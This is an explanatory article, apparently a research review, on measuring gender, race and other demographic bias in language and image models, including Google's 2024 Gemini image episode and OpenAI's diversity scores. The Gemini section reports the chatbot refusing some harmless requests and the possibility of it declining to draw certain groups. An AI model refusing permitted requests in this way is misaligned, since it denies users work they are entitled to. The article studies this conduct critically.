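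The one success came where the test and the application had most in common, since WEAT and the coreference sentences both use career words. Later work supports this explanation. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the application tests, so that both tests measured the same bias. The correlation with coreference became moderate to high, but it stayed close to zero for hate speech. Conversely, in *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an internal measure that had correlated strongly with bias in an application no longer did so when the researchers calculated it on a different dataset, and it accounted for only 2.5 percent of the variation.

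### When associations carry over

In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues argue that the earlier results have made people too relaxed about bias in the underlying model. If bias did not carry over from a model to its applications, developers would have little reason to remove it from the model. Sivakumar and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, found that bias carried over very strongly in four language models: two sizes of Llama 3, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B.

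They used the 3,160 sentences of WinoBias, which refer to people by occupation, such as a physician and a secretary. First they recorded which occupation each model tended to link with the pronoun when it continued the text. Then they asked the same thing as a multiple-choice question, sometimes with a few worked examples. For every occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. The correlation between the two sets of results, across 40 occupations and five repetitions, was at least 0.94 in every model. With a different set of questions, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion, but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

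The high figures for gender are less surprising than they look, because both sides of the comparison used the same sentences. The result shows that a model's associations persist when a task is rephrased as a question, but not that they predict the characters in a bedtime story.

A correlation also doesn't measure the size of a bias. When the researchers switched to multiple choice, the average gap between male and female pronouns in the larger Llama 3 model fell by more than half, from 22 to 10 percentage points, but the occupations kept their order and the correlation remained 0.94.

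Some additions to the prompt even changed the order. When Sivakumar and colleagues began each question for the smaller Llama 3 model with a statement that most workers in the two jobs were of the unexpected gender, the average gap fell from 28 points to 9 and the correlation became negative (−0.47). More conventional methods, such as asking the model to reconsider its answer, had almost no effect. Everyday requests contain far more context than a WinoBias sentence, and some of that context may have the same effect as the added statements.

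### The order of jobs and the strength of the bias

Lum and colleagues compared models, while Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within each model, so both could be right about the same models. In this invented example, two models each complete short fragments and write stories about three occupations. The figures are the percentages of workers who are male.

| | Carpenter | Lawyer | Nurse | Neutrality score |
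|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, short test | 90 | 60 | 20 | 0.53 |
| Model C, stories | 70 | 50 | 30 | 0.27 |
| Model D, short test | 75 | 55 | 35 | 0.30 |
| Model D, stories | 95 | 60 | 10 | 0.63 |

The short test makes Model D look less biased, but anyone who chose Model D for that reason would get the more stereotyped stories. Sivakumar and colleagues would still report almost perfect carry-over from the test to the stories, because the correlation between the two is above 0.99 within each model.

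Most of the evidence fits this explanation, though real results are messier. The same jobs seem to lean male fairly consistently, probably because models learn these associations from the same kinds of text. The strength of the lean, and any general preference for male or female characters, depend much more on the task, the wording and the developer's later training. A short test can therefore support the claim that a model associates nursing with women, but it is poor evidence that one model will write more balanced stories than another, which is what buyers and regulators usually want to know.

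How much the two tests overlap can matter too. Sivakumar and colleagues found very high correlations for gender when both tests used the same sentences, and in *Choose Your Lenses* the correlation disappeared when the dataset changed. But overlap doesn't guarantee agreement, since matching the word lists still left almost no correlation with hate speech detection. The short test and the personas shared no sentences, yet their stereotype scores agreed across occupations. An auditor who reports that a short test "predicts" a realistic task should therefore say how different the two were.

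### What happens during training

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, give an example of the general preference changing while the order of jobs persists. They studied OLMo 3, whose developers have released copies from each stage of training as well as the finished model. The base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks that a computer can mark.

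The researchers asked each copy for short life stories of people in 15 occupations without specifying gender, then used another model to identify each main character's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first of these stages, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise a 50 percent share of women to 76 percent, but a 5 percent share to only 14 percent. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses the most likely. Outside the most male-dominated jobs, the finished model's characters were female more often than actual workers are, according to American labor statistics.

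The base model can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the opening of a first-person story to continue, while the later copies received an instruction. Some of the change at the first step may therefore come from the prompt, which makes the size of that step uncertain. The later copies all received the same kind of prompt, but their odds ratios have wide, overlapping intervals, so the steady rise from stage to stage is less certain than the overall shift. The training examples don't explain the shift, since female words were only 7.7 percent more common than male ones and most of the people mentioned in the chosen occupations were men.

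In a second experiment, the prompt stated the character's gender. Training made stories about men more varied in content by 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations over the base model, depending on the training stage. Stories about women gained about 0.3 after the first stage and showed no clear gain over the base model after later stages. This difference largely disappeared when the prompt did not specify a gender and the model supplied one, so an audit using only neutral prompts would have missed it. Tests of the finished model alone could not have traced the difference to training.

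### Associations that outputs do not show

A model may also treat groups differently in its internal calculations while its answers look the same. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such differences in two Gemma 2 models and one Llama 3 model, all fairly small. They wrote sentences that an expert might use, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and sentences from a beginner. Subtracting the average internal representation of the second set from that of the first gave a direction, e. If h is the model's internal representation at the end of a user's message, the expertise score is

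E = h · e / ‖e‖

which measures how far the representation extends in the expert direction.

They then asked 100 work questions for each of 20 professions, adding remarks such as "For reference, I'm a woman." They compared the expertise score with the answer's reading level, which they measured by combining two formulas based on sentence length and difficult words. As one would hope, the score was higher for adults than for children, and usually higher for users who stated a relevant profession. It also varied with attributes that should not matter. One Gemma model had higher scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, while the other had high scores for low-income, Hispanic and Black users. Reading levels varied with income but hardly with race or gender.

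The evidence for race and gender is weaker than the main claim suggests. The text describes some groups as scoring differently from others, but the caption of the chart showing these scores reports no significant differences. The scores also don't follow a single stereotype, since the second Gemma model had high scores for several groups that people often underestimate.

Fuentes and Mueller tested whether the expert direction affects behavior by adding it to the models' internal representations or subtracting it. Adding it made answers harder to read. In a hiring test with 111 résumés for an IT job, adding the direction raised the smaller Gemma model's acceptance rate from 50 to 75 percent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25 percent. The Llama model's scores on the direction were often higher for the candidates it rejected, so the direction was not a simple measure of competence everywhere.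 None of the models accepted candidates of different races or genders at significantly different rates.

Pushing a model hard in one internal direction shows that the direction can affect its output, but not whether the much smaller differences between groups ever change a decision. They may be too weak to do so, or they may affect something that reading level does not capture, such as a patronizing tone. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that unusual prompts or further training could make these differences affect output, but they did not test this. A developer could reasonably treat an internal difference as a reason to test more tasks, though it would be a mistake to count the difference itself as discrimination.

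### The gap for image models

Lum and colleagues tested only text, and the main image audits include no comparable study. The nearest evidence is the effect of wording on image audit results, including the conflicting results for DALL-E 3 in BAFIS and the Finnish study. Rankings of image models may therefore be as unstable as those of language models, but these studies only compare short prompts with each other.

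A closer counterpart would take models that an audit has already ranked, such as the 13 that Contreras tested, and have each one illustrate a recruitment leaflet, a textbook page and a children's story. The researchers could then check whether the ranking stayed the same. They would also need a new way to count people, because ordinary illustrations often show several, and audits built around single portraits tend to discard such pictures. A woman standing behind the engineer would either go uncounted or count as much as the engineer.

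## Generated workers in 41 occupations: what counting people leaves out

Counting the women among generated engineers does not show how much those women differ from one another or how the model describes them. Both are easier to study in text than in pictures, because a language model can easily write thousands of short profiles. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares model-written profiles of invented workers in 41 occupations with US labor statistics. In most occupations, the models wrote about nearly the same kind of person every time.

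### Profiles from four models

The researchers used a single prompt, "Generate a profile for: [occupation] in the United States", and asked for a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. They collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each of GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium, and 1,000 from DeepSeek V3.1. Each request was a new conversation, so a model could not vary its answers to offset earlier ones. The paper reports more than 1.5 million profiles, but these counts come to about 1.27 million across 41 occupations. Providers have since retired some of the model versions tested.

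The models stated each worker's gender and ethnicity, so the audit needed no labelling step and avoided the errors labelling can introduce. But the form required an ethnicity for every worker, whereas a story about a nurse may never mention one. The results therefore describe what the models fill in when they have to choose.

### Which groups the models added and removed

Averaged over occupations and models, the White share of generated workers was 31 percentage points lower than in the labor statistics, and the Black share was 9 points lower. The Hispanic share was 17 points higher and the Asian share 12 points higher. The 9-point gap is very large relative to Black workers' actual share of American jobs, which is only about one in eight. Black workers were nearly absent from many occupations and appeared mainly in a few, such as the security guards and bus drivers GPT-4 generated. All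 four models made nearly all housekeepers Hispanic, a share about 48 points higher than in the workforce.

Part of the White shortfall comes from how workers were categorized. The official survey counted a Hispanic worker who also identified as White in both groups, so its shares add up to more than 100 percent. The models could give a worker several labels but did so in fewer than 1 percent of profiles. If both sets of shares added up to 100, the four average differences would add up to about zero. They add up to −11 points, so double counting may explain about a third of the White shortfall. Van der Linden and colleagues call the missing double labels a near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity, but they explain in their appendix that most of the people concerned are Hispanic workers who also report a race.

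Women were slightly overrepresented on average. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender differed from the workforce's, and 20 of these reversals favored women. Women hold 23 percent of chef jobs but made up 59 to 100 percent of the generated chefs, depending on the model. In Gemini's output, 78 percent of engineers were women, compared with 15 percent in the workforce. Men were most overrepresented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians.

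The paper's regression analysis seems to contradict this average. For an occupation in which 36 percent of workers are women, its combined estimate for the four models is 6 points too low. But the separate estimates for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral are 7 to 11 points too high, and only Gemini's is too low, by 7.6 points. The method gives less weight to occupations that depart from the general trend, which probably include Gemini's engineers. Without this weighting, the paper's coefficients put Gemini about one point above the labor statistics. Whether these models overrepresent women in a typical occupation therefore depends partly on the statistical method.

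### Nearly one gender per occupation

The clearer result is that the workers within each occupation varied little. The table shows the share of profiles in the largest group, for each model's median occupation.

| Model | Most common gender (%) | Most common racial or ethnic group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100 | 97 |
| Mistral-medium | 100 | 86 |
| GPT-4 | 99 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89 | 62 |

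The researchers also calculated entropy, the measure of variety that the Stable Bias audit used. With two genders, it ranges from 0 to 1. The workforce averaged 0.66, the entropy of an occupation where 17 percent of workers are in the minority gender. Gemini averaged 0.45, equivalent to about 9 percent, and Mistral 0.15, or about 2 percent. For race and ethnicity, Gemini came close to the workforce (1.26 against 1.32), while the other models scored between 0.62 and 0.83. But even Gemini made 99.9 percent of its housekeepers and 96 percent of its cooks Hispanic.

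An average over occupations can hide this completely, as in an invented example with four occupations of equal size.

| Occupation | Women in the workforce (%) | Women in the profiles (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Manager | 40 | 0 | −40 |
| Accountant | 60 | 100 | +40 |
| Nurse | 90 | 100 | +10 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The model matches the workforce on average and generates equal numbers of women and men overall. But it generates ten men when asked for ten managers and ten women when asked for ten accountants.

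*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) uses an average of this kind to score ten language models on 106 occupations. If Pᵢ is the percentage of men in occupation i, and N is the number of occupations, the score is

(1/N) Σ (Pᵢ in the stories − Pᵢ in the benchmark)

which would be zero for the invented model. Fortunately, the study also reports individual occupations. Women made up at least 80 percent of the characters in 35 of them, while men did so in only five.

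Averaging the absolute differences would reveal the problem in the example, since the result is 25 points, and so would entropy. But neither measures how much people differ among the women or among the men. To measure that, an auditor also has to compare names, ages and life stories, which van der Linden and colleagues left for later work.

It is debatable whether any single answer is a mistake. A woman is a reasonable answer for someone who asks for one nurse, because most nurses are women. Uniformity becomes a problem when a designer treats 500 such profiles as a picture of the profession, or when thousands of people ask separately and all get the same person. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest comparing requests for "a typical engineer" and "a random engineer" to test whether the models can vary their answers when prompted to. However, a tendency to generate the likeliest worker cannot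 explain the female chefs. The researchers suspect that developers' safety training overcorrected some occupations, which is plausible, but they had no access to the training.

The models also gave men and women similar pay. In 25 occupations with usable official figures, men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women. In the occupations where a model generated both men and women, the median gap was zero for three of the four models and $750 for Gemini. Readers may prefer profiles in which women earn as much as men, but a researcher who used these profiles to simulate real employees would miss the wage gap.

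### Combining gender and race

Separate counts of gender and race can both look balanced when whole groups are missing. Suppose that a model generates 100 engineers:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 | 50 |
| Men | 50 | 0 |

A set of generated engineers could be half women and half Black yet include no Black women. The Stable Bias audit found a less extreme case of this in Dall·E 2. van der Linden and colleagues could not compare such combinations with the workforce, because the official tables they used do not break down each occupation by gender and race together. Individual records from the survey behind those tables could supply estimates, but the estimates for small occupations would be based on very few people.

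In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) took an approach that needs no workforce data. They asked 12 language models to "Brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles", including gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class and occupation, until they had 10,000 different profiles from each. They then measured how strongly pairs of attributes went together, using a statistic called Cramér's V:

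V = √(χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1)))

Here n is the number of profiles, and k and r are the numbers of categories in the two attributes. The term χ² measures how far the combinations differ from those expected if the attributes were unrelated. V is 0 when there is no association and 1 when the association is as strong as possible, as it is between gender and race in the table above.

Cao and colleagues rescaled V so that scores above 1 count as very high. In GPT-5's profiles, social class had only moderate associations with gender (0.40) and with sexual orientation (0.42). But combining gender with orientation showed that GPT-5 and several other models often placed bisexual men in the lower class and bisexual women mostly in the middle class. The same procedure would work for gender and race.

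The method also misses any imbalance that is the same in every occupation. If 90 percent of the workers in each one were men, the score for gender and occupation would be zero. The researchers also removed duplicate profiles before the analysis, which discards evidence of repetition. The scores are more useful for tracking associations from one release to the next. Averaged over 16 pairs of attributes, GPT-5 scored 0.95, compared with 0.68 for the older GPT-4o. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports a similarly uneven record for image models, with gender bias growing from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL and then partly receding in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

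### How biographies describe women and men

A model can write about many women and still describe them differently from men. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations, without mentioning gender. They inferred each character's gender from pronouns and titles such as "Ms." On average, the models wrote about more women than men, and women made up a larger share of the characters than of the workforce.

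The shares for single occupations are less precise than the paper suggests. It reports standard errors below 0.3 percentage points, which match the result of dividing by the sample size of 200 instead of its square root. The correct standard errors are as large as 3.5 points, which is still too small to overturn the general finding.

Non-binary characters never appeared in the GPT-3.5 or Llama results, and appeared in fewer than half of the occupations for GPT-4o-mini. The counting rule may be part of the reason. It classified a character as non-binary only if the text contained a phrase such as "nonbinary" or "they/them", so a biography that only called an engineer "they" went uncounted. The rule could not assign a gender to nearly 20 percent of GPT-3.5's texts.

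To compare descriptions, Mickel and colleagues kept generating until they had at least 100 texts about women and 100 about men for each prompt and occupation. They identified the words that were significantly more common for each gender. They did the same with texts from prompts that specified a gender, such as "a surgeon who is a woman". Using word embeddings, they then measured how close the distinctive words from the neutral prompts came to those from the gendered prompts. For two sets of words C and T, the distance is

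D(C, T) = (1/|C|) Σ (distance from each word in C to the nearest word in T)

and the score for C is

D(C, words for specified women) − D(C, words for specified men)

If the two distances were 0.4 and 0.6, the score would be −0.2, meaning that the words in C are closer to the descriptions of specified women. The score was negative for women and positive for men in every occupation and model that the researchers could test. So even when the user hadn't specified a doctor's gender, the models wrote different biographies for women and men, rather than one standard biography with a random pronoun. This is probably because a biography starts with a name, and once a model has written "Sarah", it continues much as if the user had asked for a woman.

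To see what the differences were about, the researchers sorted the distinctive words into 1,500 clusters. About 90 percent of the clusters were clearly associated with one gender, partly because the words were chosen for differing between genders. Thirty clusters showed such an association in at least three occupations for every model, which is better evidence of a general pattern. Those associated with women included words about empathy, yoga, inspiration, awards, diversity and advocacy. One associated with men was about sports. Another cluster contained "woman" and "female", with no equivalent for men.

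Mickel and colleagues argue that flattering words can also do harm, because stories of inspiring women who win awards suggest that individual effort is enough to overcome discrimination, and stories of women who promote diversity make fixing the workplace look like women's job. The second point is more convincing, because a biography of an award-winning engineer may also encourage readers. The contrast between women and men is also only partial. When the prompt specified a gender, the distinctive words for female software engineers included "stereotypes" and "resilience", but also "algorithms" and "doctorate". Those for men included "github", "cycling" and "podcasts".

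The researchers warn that adding women without changing how models describe them may spread the stereotypes further. If 30 percent of a model's female engineers campaign for diversity, and a developer raises the number of women from 20 to 70 in every 100 engineers, the number of female campaigners rises from 6 to 21. But the number of women who appear simply as engineers also rises, from 14 to 49, so readers are not obviously worse off.

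### Laundry, lawns and money

Occupation lists also leave out everything people do outside work. Girrbach and colleagues tested 575 occupations, 1,405 activities, 737 places and 500 objects, with prompts such as "a person and a pillow". The activities came from American online workers' descriptions of things they had recently done. Five image models each generated 200 pictures per prompt, 40 for each of five openings such as "a person", "someone" and "a colleague". The table shows the average share of women for some groups of activities.

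| Activity | Women (%) |
|---|---|
| Looking after a baby | 88 |
| Crafts | 85 |
| Laundry | 68 |
| Washing dishes | 66 |
| Watering the lawn | 46 |
| Job interviews | 41 |
| Regular work | 34 |
| Making or worrying about money | 24 |
| Watching television | 13 |
| Computer games | 9 |
| Car maintenance | 8 |
| Football | 2 |

Places leaned towards men even more than activities did. Women made up 68 percent of the people in schools but only 9 percent of those in industrial workplaces. Objects had milder effects, and most produced a mix centered on about 40 percent women. Occupations were the most polarized category, ranging from about 96 percent women in nursing jobs to almost none in construction. An audit that uses only occupations may therefore exaggerate how strongly gender affects a model's pictures in general, and miss gender patterns in activities, such as women doing laundry and men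 watching television.

The exact percentages depend on how software grouped the prompts. Prompts about mowing the lawn produced 3 percent women in one grouping and 15 percent in another. A few prompts were not neutral, such as those about spending time with a son.

Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the models exaggerate real differences in household life, as they do for occupations, but say that no statistics exist to test this. Time-use surveys, in which people record what they did during a day, could provide a comparison for at least some chores. The researchers instead used a 1989 study of how couples divided housework. It listed making the bed and vacuuming as shared chores, but some of the image models mostly showed women doing them.

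The details of a scene can shift the result further. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) used software to search for wordings that push pictures towards one gender. For prompts about a person in some context, men and women each appeared in 35 percent of the pictures before the search. Wordings chosen to favor men raised the share of men to 80 percent, and wordings chosen to favor women raised the share of women to 69 percent. In *Beyond the Prompt*, adding "corporate" to a request for a portrait of a hospital worker produced more men, and adding "beautiful" produced more women, though neither word had much effect on Qwen-Image.

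### What further measurements would cost

Variation within an occupation is the easiest to add, because auditors can calculate it from counts they already have. If 60 profiles of nurses include no men, men's long-run share is probably below 5 percent. Detecting repeated life stories takes more work because it requires a measure of similarity between texts. That measure can itself be biased, as the study of similar-looking Middle Eastern faces showed.

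Combining gender and race requires larger samples. If Black women make up 3 percent of the engineers a model generates, estimating that share to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 outputs. That is practical for text but laborious for pictures that people have to label. The auditor may also find no reliable workforce figure for comparison.

Comparing how a model describes women and men is hardest for occupations where it generates almost entirely one gender. Mickel and colleagues needed about 1,000 texts per occupation and prompt to find enough of each gender, and had to drop occupations where either gender made up less than 10 percent, which left fewer than 36 of the 63. Specifying the gender in the prompt avoids this problem, but the results then describe only what happens when users ask for a woman or a man. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* specifies gender this way for pictures, with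 one woman and one man in each of 64 occupations. Auditors would need many pairs per occupation to tell a pattern from chance, and people to judge differences in posture, dress and rank.

Testing more settings produces more outputs and more associations than auditors can easily interpret. Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, gave 23 language models a single demographic detail and collected more than 650,000 stories in ten languages. It found over 1,500 associations that appeared more often than expected, then had to ask a panel of people which were harmful.

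## Google's Gemini images of 2024: when more varied output was judged wrong

Researchers who count the people in generated images usually treat more variety as an improvement. In February 2024, Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people, partly because the pictures were varied where they should not have been. Users had asked for historical figures and received pictures of Black Vikings and Black soldiers in Nazi uniform. The episode drew attention to how developers adjust users' requests, and a US presidential order on which AI systems the government may buy later cited it as an example.

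### What happened in February 2024

Google added images of people to Gemini at the beginning of February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, Gemini's historical pictures were spreading widely online. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over its pictures of Nazi soldiers and Vikings, and over its apparent refusal to generate pictures of white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described pictures that often downplayed or ignored white people. Google turned off images of people on February 22, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

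The reaction was already political. Eastern Mirror (2024) reported that Elon Musk had accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", and that an Indian minister was concerned that Gemini might have broken Indian law.

Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. But the tuning did not allow for requests that "should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. He said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group.

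The variety was deliberate, but Google said that applying it to historical pictures was a mistake. Google let Gemini generate images of people again later that year, with a newer model.

### Hidden changes to the prompt

Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked. Google could have retrained the image model, given the chatbot new instructions, or altered each user's prompt before the image model received it. OpenAI has described its own adjustments in more detail, and they suggest how such a mistake can happen.

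In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique intended to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. It applied when a prompt described a person, such as "firefighter", without specifying race or gender. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique. OpenAI did not give the starting figure, so the rise could have been from 2 to 24 percent or from 8 to 96 percent. The evaluation also counted only whether users noticed diversity, so pictures of Black Vikings would have improved the result. In the later Stable Bias audit, DALL·E 2 was still the least varied of three models, which suggests that the technique had little effect on the audit's prompts or did not apply to them.

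OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how ChatGPT rewrites a vague request as a more detailed prompt before sending it to the image model. In an early trial, the people in the pictures tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI therefore tuned ChatGPT to specify more diverse people when the user had left this open. A request for "a portrait of a veterinarian" could then produce several different veterinarians, with details the user had not specified.

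A very simple system of this kind might check whether the prompt mentions a person but no gender or ethnicity, choose a description such as "South Asian woman" at random, and add it to the prompt. This works for "a firefighter" but not for "a Viking", because the word implies a good deal about where the person came from. It doesn't name an ethnicity, though, so the prompt is neutral by the usual definition.

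OpenAI had encountered milder forms of this problem, which it called "over-grounding", four months before the Gemini episode. Rewriting prompts sometimes changed details that users had specified, added people to scenes, or gave human traits to non-human things. Descriptions could also spread from one figure to another. In a prompt about two musicians, calling the guitarist Asian made the violinist look Asian too, although the prompt did not specify her ethnicity.

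OpenAI also scored different versions of the system on how well they rewrote prompts, using its own standard of ideal behavior. Tuning ChatGPT's instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second language model to revise the prompt raised it to 77.1. OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and users' experience, so the remaining errors were partly the result of a product decision.

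### Why an occupation test would have missed the problem

A model that made Gemini's mistake would have scored well on most of the audits described so far. Suppose a system adds a random gender and one of four ethnicities to every prompt that names neither. An auditor who asks for 100 doctors, 100 engineers and 100 nurses will get about equal numbers of women and men, and about 25 percent from each ethnic group, which is nearly perfect when measured against equal shares. The auditor would find the failure only by asking for people whose gender or ethnicity is already clear from the context.

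Raghavan distinguishes between requests that call for different results. The table compares what a user could reasonably expect with what the invented system would draw.

| Prompt | Reasonable result | Result from the invented system |
|---|---|---|
| A person walking a dog | People of various ethnicities | People of various ethnicities |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | White people | White people |
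| A Viking | People who look northern European | People of various ethnicities |

A test that uses only the first kind of prompt can't distinguish a system that adds variety only where it fits the context from one that adds it to everything. The two systems differ only on prompts like "a Viking", which occupation lists leave out.

Audits can also miss refusals. If a chatbot draws "a Black doctor" but declines to draw "a white doctor", a count of the finished pictures will leave out the refusal. To detect it, the auditor would have to send matching requests for different groups and record how often each one produced a picture.

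Even an accurate count of the people shown can mislead about harm. An auditor who wants more Black people in the output would record a picture of a Black man in Nazi uniform as progress. But many viewers would find the picture offensive because it places a member of a group that the Nazis persecuted among the persecutors. Raghavan conceded that some of Gemini's pictures were offensive as well as inaccurate.

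### How OpenAI scored variety in 2025

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contains the company's most detailed published figures on variety. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the addendum covers its ability to generate images. OpenAI used prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", as well as prompts for groups, such as three construction workers. It repeated each prompt 20 times and reported three kinds of score:

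- the share of people in each group;
- the percentage of prompts that produced more than one group in the 20 attempts;
- the entropy of the results, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The results for prompts about one person were as follows.

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Women (%) | 14 | 21 |
| Prompts that produced both genders (%) | 35 | 46 |
| Entropy for gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| White people (%) | 90 | 67 |
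| Prompts that produced more than one race (%) | 52 | 85 |
| Entropy for race | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| People with light skin (%) | 90 | 59 |
| Prompts that produced more than one skin tone (%) | 61 | 96 |
| Entropy for skin tone | 0.18 | 0.50 |

GPT-4o did better on every measure, but its gender results were still very uneven. More than half of the prompts produced the same gender 20 times in a row. For groups, women made up 44 percent of the people, and every prompt produced both genders. Part of that difference may come from the larger number of people, since 20 pictures of three workers give a model 60 chances to include a woman.

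The percentage of prompts whose pictures show more than one group is easy to understand but very lenient, because 19 men and one woman count the same as ten of each. It also depends heavily on the number of pictures per prompt. A model that draws women 5 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of producing at least one in 20 pictures, and a more than 99 percent chance in 100.

### An entropy score for doctors and for signers

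OpenAI's score is the entropy from the Stable Bias audit divided by its maximum. With pᵢ again the share of group i, and k the number of groups, this gives

H = −(Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / log₂ k

If 15 of 20 pictures of a doctor show men and five show women, the score is

H = −(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25) / log₂ 2 = 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81

The entropy would be 1 for a set of ten men and ten women, and 0 for a set of 20 men. A set of 19 men and one woman scores 0.29, so GPT-4o's average of 0.27 for gender is very low. OpenAI seems to have calculated the entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results, because the overall shares of 79 and 21 percent would give a much higher score of 0.74.

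Entropy depends only on each group's share of the pictures, so it is highest when the shares are equal, whatever the user asked for. For the prompt "a signer of the US Declaration of Independence", an accurate set of 20 pictures scores 0, because all 56 signers were men. A set with 15 men and five women scores 0.81, the same as for the doctors, and a set with ten of each scores the maximum of 1. Swapping the groups doesn't change the score, so 15 women and five men would also score 0.81.

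Adding historical prompts to the test does not solve this if the auditor averages all the scores. On a test with 90 occupation prompts and ten prompts about all-male historical groups, a model that always draws equal numbers of women and men would score 1.0. A better model, which does this for the occupations but draws only men for the historical groups, would score 0.9, so the auditor would rank it below the model with the Gemini fault.

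OpenAI avoided this by giving such prompts a separate test, called "ahistorical and unrealistic bias". The test measures how often the people pictured have the expected attributes for prompts such as "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". DALL·E 3 scored 92 percent and GPT-4o 97 percent. The test applies only when the user has not specified who should appear. If a user asks for a Black Founding Father, perhaps for a stage production, OpenAI expects the model to draw one.

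Both results are needed to tell whether a model has repeated Gemini's mistake, because a model could do well on the Founding Fathers by always drawing white men, or do well on variety by varying everyone, including the Founding Fathers. However, OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts in the historical test. One of its two examples, the Founding Fathers, concerns particular people with known faces, but the other, "a stereotypical Indian person", does not. People in India's far northeast often look East Asian to outsiders, so the expected answer to that prompt is itself a stereotype.

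OpenAI's stated goals are not entirely consistent. The company wrote that the figures do not imply a single correct balance of gender or race, yet it treated higher entropy as better and planned to use entropy to measure progress. It also hoped eventually to tailor images for vague requests to the user's location. A model that succeeded at this in a country where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group would score worse on entropy.

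OpenAI's system cards for its latest image models contain no scores for demographic variety or historical accuracy. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, mainly report how well OpenAI's safeguards stop sexual, violent, hateful and other prohibited images. OpenAI may still run the older tests privately, but outsiders can't use them to compare the new models with GPT-4o.

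### What happens when users request diversity

Users can also ask for variety themselves. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, tested such requests on five image models: DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4, FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion XL Turbo and Grok-2 Image. They asked each model for images of athletes, chief executives, nurses, software engineers and teachers.

The plain prompts were short descriptions such as "A CEO in an office". The second version asked for a single person and added, "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch; avoid stereotypes; realistic style." Each model made ten pictures for each occupation and version, about 500 in total. At least two of four annotators labelled each picture. They agreed well about gender (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) and somewhat less about race (0.74). The analysis excluded pictures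 with racial labels rarer than Asian, Black and White.

The table averages the published results over the five occupations.

| Model | Women, plain prompt (%) | Women, diversity requested (%) | White, plain prompt (%) | White, diversity requested (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 64 | 72 | 4 | 16 |
| Imagen 4 | 58 | 84 | 66 | 8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57 | 60 | 76 | 42 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 40 | 78 | 66 | 0 |
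| Grok-2 Image | 40 | 82 | 68 | 8 |

The request often replaced one uniform group in the pictures with another. Grok-2's chief executives and software engineers went from all men to all women, while its nurses and teachers remained all women. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's nurses went from all White to all Black, and its teachers from all White to all Asian. Imagen 4's software engineers went from no women to 90 percent women.

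Across all 25 combinations of model and occupation, the request raised the average share of women from 52 to 75 percent, but the average distance from an even split hardly changed, going from 37 to 36.6 percentage points. The request therefore did little to produce a mixture of men and women in each job, although an auditor who counted only women would have reported a large change.

The wording of the request probably contributed. Raza and colleagues asked for diversity across a batch, but their sample code requests one picture at a time. A model that draws a single person has no record of the other nine pictures, so it can't balance that person against them. It will most likely draw someone whom people associate with the word "diversity" every time. Software that chooses a description at random before each picture avoids this problem, which is one reason for developers to rewrite prompts.

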